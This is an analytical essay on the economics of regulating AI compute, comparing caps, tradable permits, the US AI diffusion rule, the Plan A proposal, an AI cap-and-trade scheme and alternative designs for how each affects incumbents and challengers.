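Antitrust law gives companies much more freedom to lobby together for a law than to make private agreements with each other. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads didn't break the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that hurt truckers. An AI company that wants everyone to slow down is therefore safer lobbying for a mandatory limit than agreeing on one with its competitors, although critics will accuse it of regulatory capture.

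Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on whom it binds. Suppose one developer trains its best model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a challenger uses 2 × 10²⁶. If both increase their compute fivefold each year, the challenger is a year behind. The challenger would catch up in compute if only the leader paused for a year, but if both paused, it would stay a year behind while the leader sold the stronger model for another year. We can't tell from Amodei's call alone which of these he wanted, but a proposal that stopped challengers well below the leaders' level would need a safety reason that applied to the challengers' weaker models too.

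## How caps, permits and other designs change who gains

If governments enforced a slowdown by limiting compute, they would have to decide who gets the remaining compute. Companies would therefore have more reason to capture the regulator under a cap than under a reporting duty. An incumbent profits from a reporting duty only if the cost of complying holds back a rival, but a permit to use scarce compute is worth money to its holder even if no rival drops out.

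### What a permit is worth

Economists call the extra income from owning something in limited supply a scarcity rent. Suppose data centers can supply the use of an H100 for a year at a cost of $10,000, however many customers want one, and that demand follows

P = 30,000 − 20 × Q

where P is the yearly price in dollars and Q is the number of chips rented, in thousands. Without a limit the price is $10,000 and customers rent 1 million chips. If the government caps the total at 600,000, the price rises to $18,000. Supplying a chip still costs $10,000, so a permit for one is worth $8,000 a year, and all the permits together are worth $4.8 billion. By comparison, the $6 million reporting duty in the earlier example would cost ten developers $60 million in total. Customers also lose $1.6 billion of benefit from the 400,000 chips they can no longer rent, and nobody receives that money.

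The government can auction the permits or give them free to companies that already use compute, a method called grandfathering. The price of compute is the same either way, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it for $8,000. The two methods differ in who gets the rent. In the table, grandfathering gives each company permits for 60% of its past use.

| Developer | Past use (chips) | Free permits | Permits needed now | Result with free permits | Result with an auction |
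|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | 600,000 | 360,000 | 330,000 | Gains $240 million | Pays $2.64 billion |
| Second incumbent | 300,000 | 180,000 | 165,000 | Gains $120 million | Pays $1.32 billion |
| Small developer | 100,000 | 60,000 | 55,000 | Gains $40 million | Pays $440 million |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | Pays $400 million | Pays $400 million |

The newcomer pays $400 million whether permits are auctioned or given away, but with free permits the money goes to its rivals, which got theirs for nothing. The rivals may also refuse to sell. If the newcomer's arrival would cost the large incumbent more than $400 million in profits, the incumbent does better by leaving its permits unused than by selling them. In an auction, rivals can't block the newcomer by refusing to sell, though the incumbent could still outbid it unless the government limits how many permits one company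 may hold.

Older permit systems show how valuable such rights can become. New York City limited the number of taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. Owners therefore stood to lose a lot if the city issued more. When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, electricity companies got most of their permits free and still added much of the permits' value to their prices. Since 2013, most have had to buy their permits.

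With an auction, however, the government gains from scarcity. If it raised the cap in the example to 800,000 chips, its revenue would fall from $4.8 billion to $3.2 billion, although customers would gain $2.8 billion. A government that cared only about revenue would lower the cap to 500,000.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US government came close to rationing chips among most of the world's countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the AI diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. The United States and 18 allies were in a first tier with few restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, were almost entirely shut out. Most other countries were in a middle tier, where companies without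 special approval would share a limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027.

A company could avoid the country limit by becoming an approved buyer. Universal status was open only to companies based in the first tier that met high security standards. This status let them place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies based in the middle tier could instead apply for national status, one country at a time. Their ceiling rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents per country by the end of 2027.

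A limit set as a percentage of a company's chips lets a bigger company install more of them. A company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 50,000 could have put only 3,500 there. Universal status would also have let large American cloud companies sell computing power in places where unapproved local rivals could not buy enough chips, so they would have collected part of the rent from the local shortage.

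Yet some of the likely winners objected. Oracle, which rents out chips around the world, warned that the rule would give much of the market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft said at first that it could meet the security standards, but in February its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the limits on middle-tier countries. He argued that customers in places such as India and Switzerland would doubt they could get enough American chips and look for other suppliers. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, accused the government of rigging the market and complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. These objections are good evidence that the chip and cloud companies had not arranged the rule for their own benefit.

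Anthropic supported the rule but wanted part of it tightened. The rule exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 1,700 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A buyer could use the exemption every year without reducing its country's allocation. Anthropic asked for a lower limit because smugglers could exploit orders of that size. The change would also have burdened small developers abroad, some of whom might compete with Anthropic. However, smuggling was a real problem, and the government did not adopt the request.

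The exemption was about a hundred times MIRI's limit of 16, so no hobbyist would have come near it. Under it, a start-up in Brazil could have bought about $50 million worth of chips in a year and used them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half months. It would have needed a licence or approved status only to grow further.

Nobody can measure what the rule did to competition, because companies never had to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The November 2026 rule on remote access brings back one feature by treating recipients in several countries better if their parent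 company is American.

### Plan A's permits and open algorithms

Plan A would limit compute itself, which would create far larger rents. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments would auction permits for new computing capacity and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens. In the scenario, automation makes the economy grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and countries use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs by 2036–37, so most people would depend on income from something other than work.

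Séb Krier objects that under Plan A a "cadre of elites" would cap the world's compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents". He also doubts that permits could pay for the plan's dividend, which he puts at $1 million a year per American by 2035. One of the plan's authors replies, in the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that tradable permits are about the most libertarian way to limit anything, because companies decide among themselves who uses the compute.

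Krier is right that the plan would create rents, because any binding cap does. But auctioning the permits would give the rents to the public, so the charge that the plan enriches incumbents is weak. The danger is that citizens who lived on permit revenue might oppose a higher cap even after researchers had shown that more compute was safe, much as taxi owners opposed more taxis. That danger would be smaller if the dividend came partly from ordinary taxes.

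Permits alone would not help challengers catch up, so Plan A would also make companies publish their algorithms. Krier compares using a ceiling to spread technology with calling rent control a housing policy, and says that forced publication would discourage companies from inventing anything. The AI Futures Project agrees that publication would discourage invention but considers this an advantage, because it wants algorithms to improve more slowly. It expects publication and the slowdown to cut AI companies' profits dramatically at first. It still thinks those companies would gain the most from an economy run on AI, and that Nvidia would keep making large profits.

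Published algorithms are of little use to a company without chips. Krier cites Epoch AI's view that better algorithms have mattered less, relative to more compute, since about 2018. Plan A addresses this by giving other countries a share of compute in return for joining. Astral Codex Ten says the expected result is about ten companies with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035, whereas a race would involve roughly three large companies in each of one or two countries.

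That forecast still allows for considerable concentration. If the leader had 100 units of compute and nine rivals had the minimum of 25, the leader would have 31% of the total and the top five companies 62%. Five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although that figure covers chip owners, not developers. The leader's advantage would matter less than it does now, because the ceiling would stop it from moving further ahead while rivals caught up. A rival with the same algorithms and a quarter of the compute could train the same model in four times as long.

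Companies would fight the duty to publish. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee expects that publishing would wipe out much of their intellectual property and that governments would more likely settle for outside auditors. A co-author of Plan A says the plan could work with less openness. It could still slow AI down, but auditors who keep the leading company's secrets would not help its challengers, so the forecast of ten companies would be harder to believe.

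### Who sets the limit

A permit system also needs someone to decide how many permits to issue and which research to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the blogger 1a3orn, examines one such dispute in the scenario, where a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban. 1a3orn points out that countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, citing the World Trade Organization's procedures.

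The lack of a published standard for raising or lowering a cap makes capture easier. A company with influence over its country's president can get a rival's method banned, and outsiders have nothing to compare the decision with. An AI Futures Project author replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better idea, and thought that even muddling through with full transparency would be better than the present situation. Transparency would help people notice a corrupt decision, but the losing company would still have nowhere to appeal.

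1a3orn also doubts that the plan would protect users' privacy. As he reads it, 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would run consumer services that keep no records, another 100 million would have a weaker privacy guarantee, and 100 billion would have none. Only about 0.1% of the total would have any guarantee. The same author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share and without the ban on open-weight models. Both changes would make the plan much easier for a libertarian to accept.

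### Cap-and-trade for small developers

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits as a way to help small developers and reduce pollution. Their cap would apply only to running models for customers. They leave out training because they think a general cap would damage research. Each company would receive free permits for electric power according to the formula

A = O × B × C

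where O is the number of FLOP it performs, B a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C an adjustment that officials could use to reward clean energy or penalize monopolistic behavior. A company that needs less power than the benchmark could sell its spare permits. They expect small, efficient companies to earn money this way, and they chose free permits so that companies wouldn't move abroad.

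The design would probably do less for small developers than they hope. Only companies above a certain number of FLOP would take part, so a university or start-up below that threshold would get no permits to sell. Among companies above it, those that do more computing can earn more permits. If two companies both use 20% less power than the benchmark, and one performs 100 times as many FLOP, it has 100 times as many permits to sell. The largest companies may also be among the most efficient. Bornstein and Bedi themselves note that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

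Their proof that companies would compute less also depends on an assumption that doesn't match the formula. They model a company that weighs the value of more FLOP, x, against a cost a for each one, and can sell unused permission at a price b. Its best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly extra compute improves the results. This is always less than it would use without the scheme, when b is zero. But the proof treats the company's allowance as fixed, whereas under the formula more computing brings more permits. If the benchmark allows 1.2 times the power an efficient company needs, each additional FLOP earns it 0.2 × b in spare permits, and its effective cost falls to a − 0.2b. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5, a fixed allowance would cut its computing by 18%, but the proposed allocation would raise it by about 5%. (Basing permits on past years' computing would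 delay this effect.) A company that found a way to answer the same questions with half the FLOP would eventually lose half its permits.

Auctioning the permits and spending the money on compute for small developers would serve the stated aim better, but it would give companies a reason to move abroad, which Bornstein and Bedi wanted to avoid.

### Designs that create no permits

Governments that mainly want to find and reduce risks have other choices. The table rates seven by how much they burden challengers and intrude on individuals.

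| Design | Burden on challengers | Intrusion on individuals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold with a revenue condition | Low | Very low | Misses rich companies with few sales |
| Threshold based on a developer's size or spending | Low | None | Misses dangerous models from small developers |
| Compute threshold that rises on a schedule | Low and steady | Very low | Lets abilities grow without scrutiny |
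| Capability tests for every model | High | Possibly high | Expensive, and developers can cheat |
| Expiry date | Depends on the rule | Limits how long it lasts | Reopens the lobbying |
| Public access to compute | Negative, since it helps them | None | Costs taxpayers money, and officials choose who benefits |
| Independent auditors | Moderate | None if limited to large developers | Auditors may depend on their clients |

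The revenue condition in the American state laws protects small challengers, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. It could train a very large model and still have almost no duties under those laws. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the full duties to companies that exceed either a revenue or a funding limit.

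A rule based on spending would cover such a company directly. If the duties applied to any developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and computing, Zhipu, with a research budget of about $300 million in 2024, would be exempt. A developer would also have no reason to keep one model just below a threshold, and the law would cover the dangers of models it uses only internally. But the rule would not cover someone who cheaply copies a large model's abilities. Regulators could keep a narrow power to name a smaller developer when tests show a specific danger, as the European Commission can with models below its threshold.

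Raising a compute threshold on a schedule keeps it from covering more challengers every year. If the threshold stayed at a tenth of the largest training run while leading developers increased their compute fivefold a year, a company two years behind them would never reach it. But its models would still improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model just below the threshold would have about 15 times the effective compute of one just below it a year earlier. An automatic increase is therefore risky, so officials could make it the default but suspend it, with published reasons, if tests of existing models found a serious danger. Because the threshold would rise unless officials acted, incumbents could not keep an old one in place through inaction.

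Tests of what a model can do track the actual risk most closely, and they would treat an efficient small model and a wasteful large one alike. If they replaced thresholds entirely, though, they would burden small developers and could apply even to people working at home. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model changes what it can do, so a law that covered every capable model might require a new test. A legislature could avoid this by requiring tests only for models above a compute or spending threshold.

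An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule, because lawmakers have to vote to keep it. It would also partly address the fear that limits on data centers will spread to home computers. But lawmakers often renew expiring rules. In 2001 Congress gave the FBI a power to collect business records that was due to expire in 2005, and it didn't lapse for good until 2020. Each renewal would also give large companies, which can pay for a new lobbying campaign every few years, another chance to get the duties rewritten. Short expiry dates work better for permits, because a company that has to buy its permits again every year can't build up a stock that it will then lobby to protect.

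Public compute lowers the biggest barrier for challengers, the price of chips, without restricting anyone's computer. At Clark's estimate of the cost, $1 billion a year in government spending would pay for 10 to 14 training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, but only one at 10²⁷. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other countries outside the United States and China could probably pool enough compute to build leading models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries.

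Free compute is also scarce, so companies will lobby for it. A lottery among qualified applicants, or a rule excluding companies above a certain revenue, would give officials less room to favor particular companies. If factories can't make more chips, a public purchase leaves fewer for other buyers. IFP (2026), an American think tank, estimates that with a fixed supply of memory, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A public program could displace a small company's order in the same way.

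Independent auditors let the public check a developer's claims without forcing it to publish its methods, so companies would find them far easier to accept than Plan A's transparency. The burden on challengers depends largely on the fee. A flat fee would weigh most on the smallest company that has to pay it, as would an equal split of Illinois's costs. If each developer instead paid 0.01% of its revenue into a common fund, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $50,000 and one with $40 billion would pay $4 million. The state could use the fund to assign and pay the auditors, so they wouldn't have to please developers to be rehired. The state would still need enough auditors who don't already work for the largest companies.
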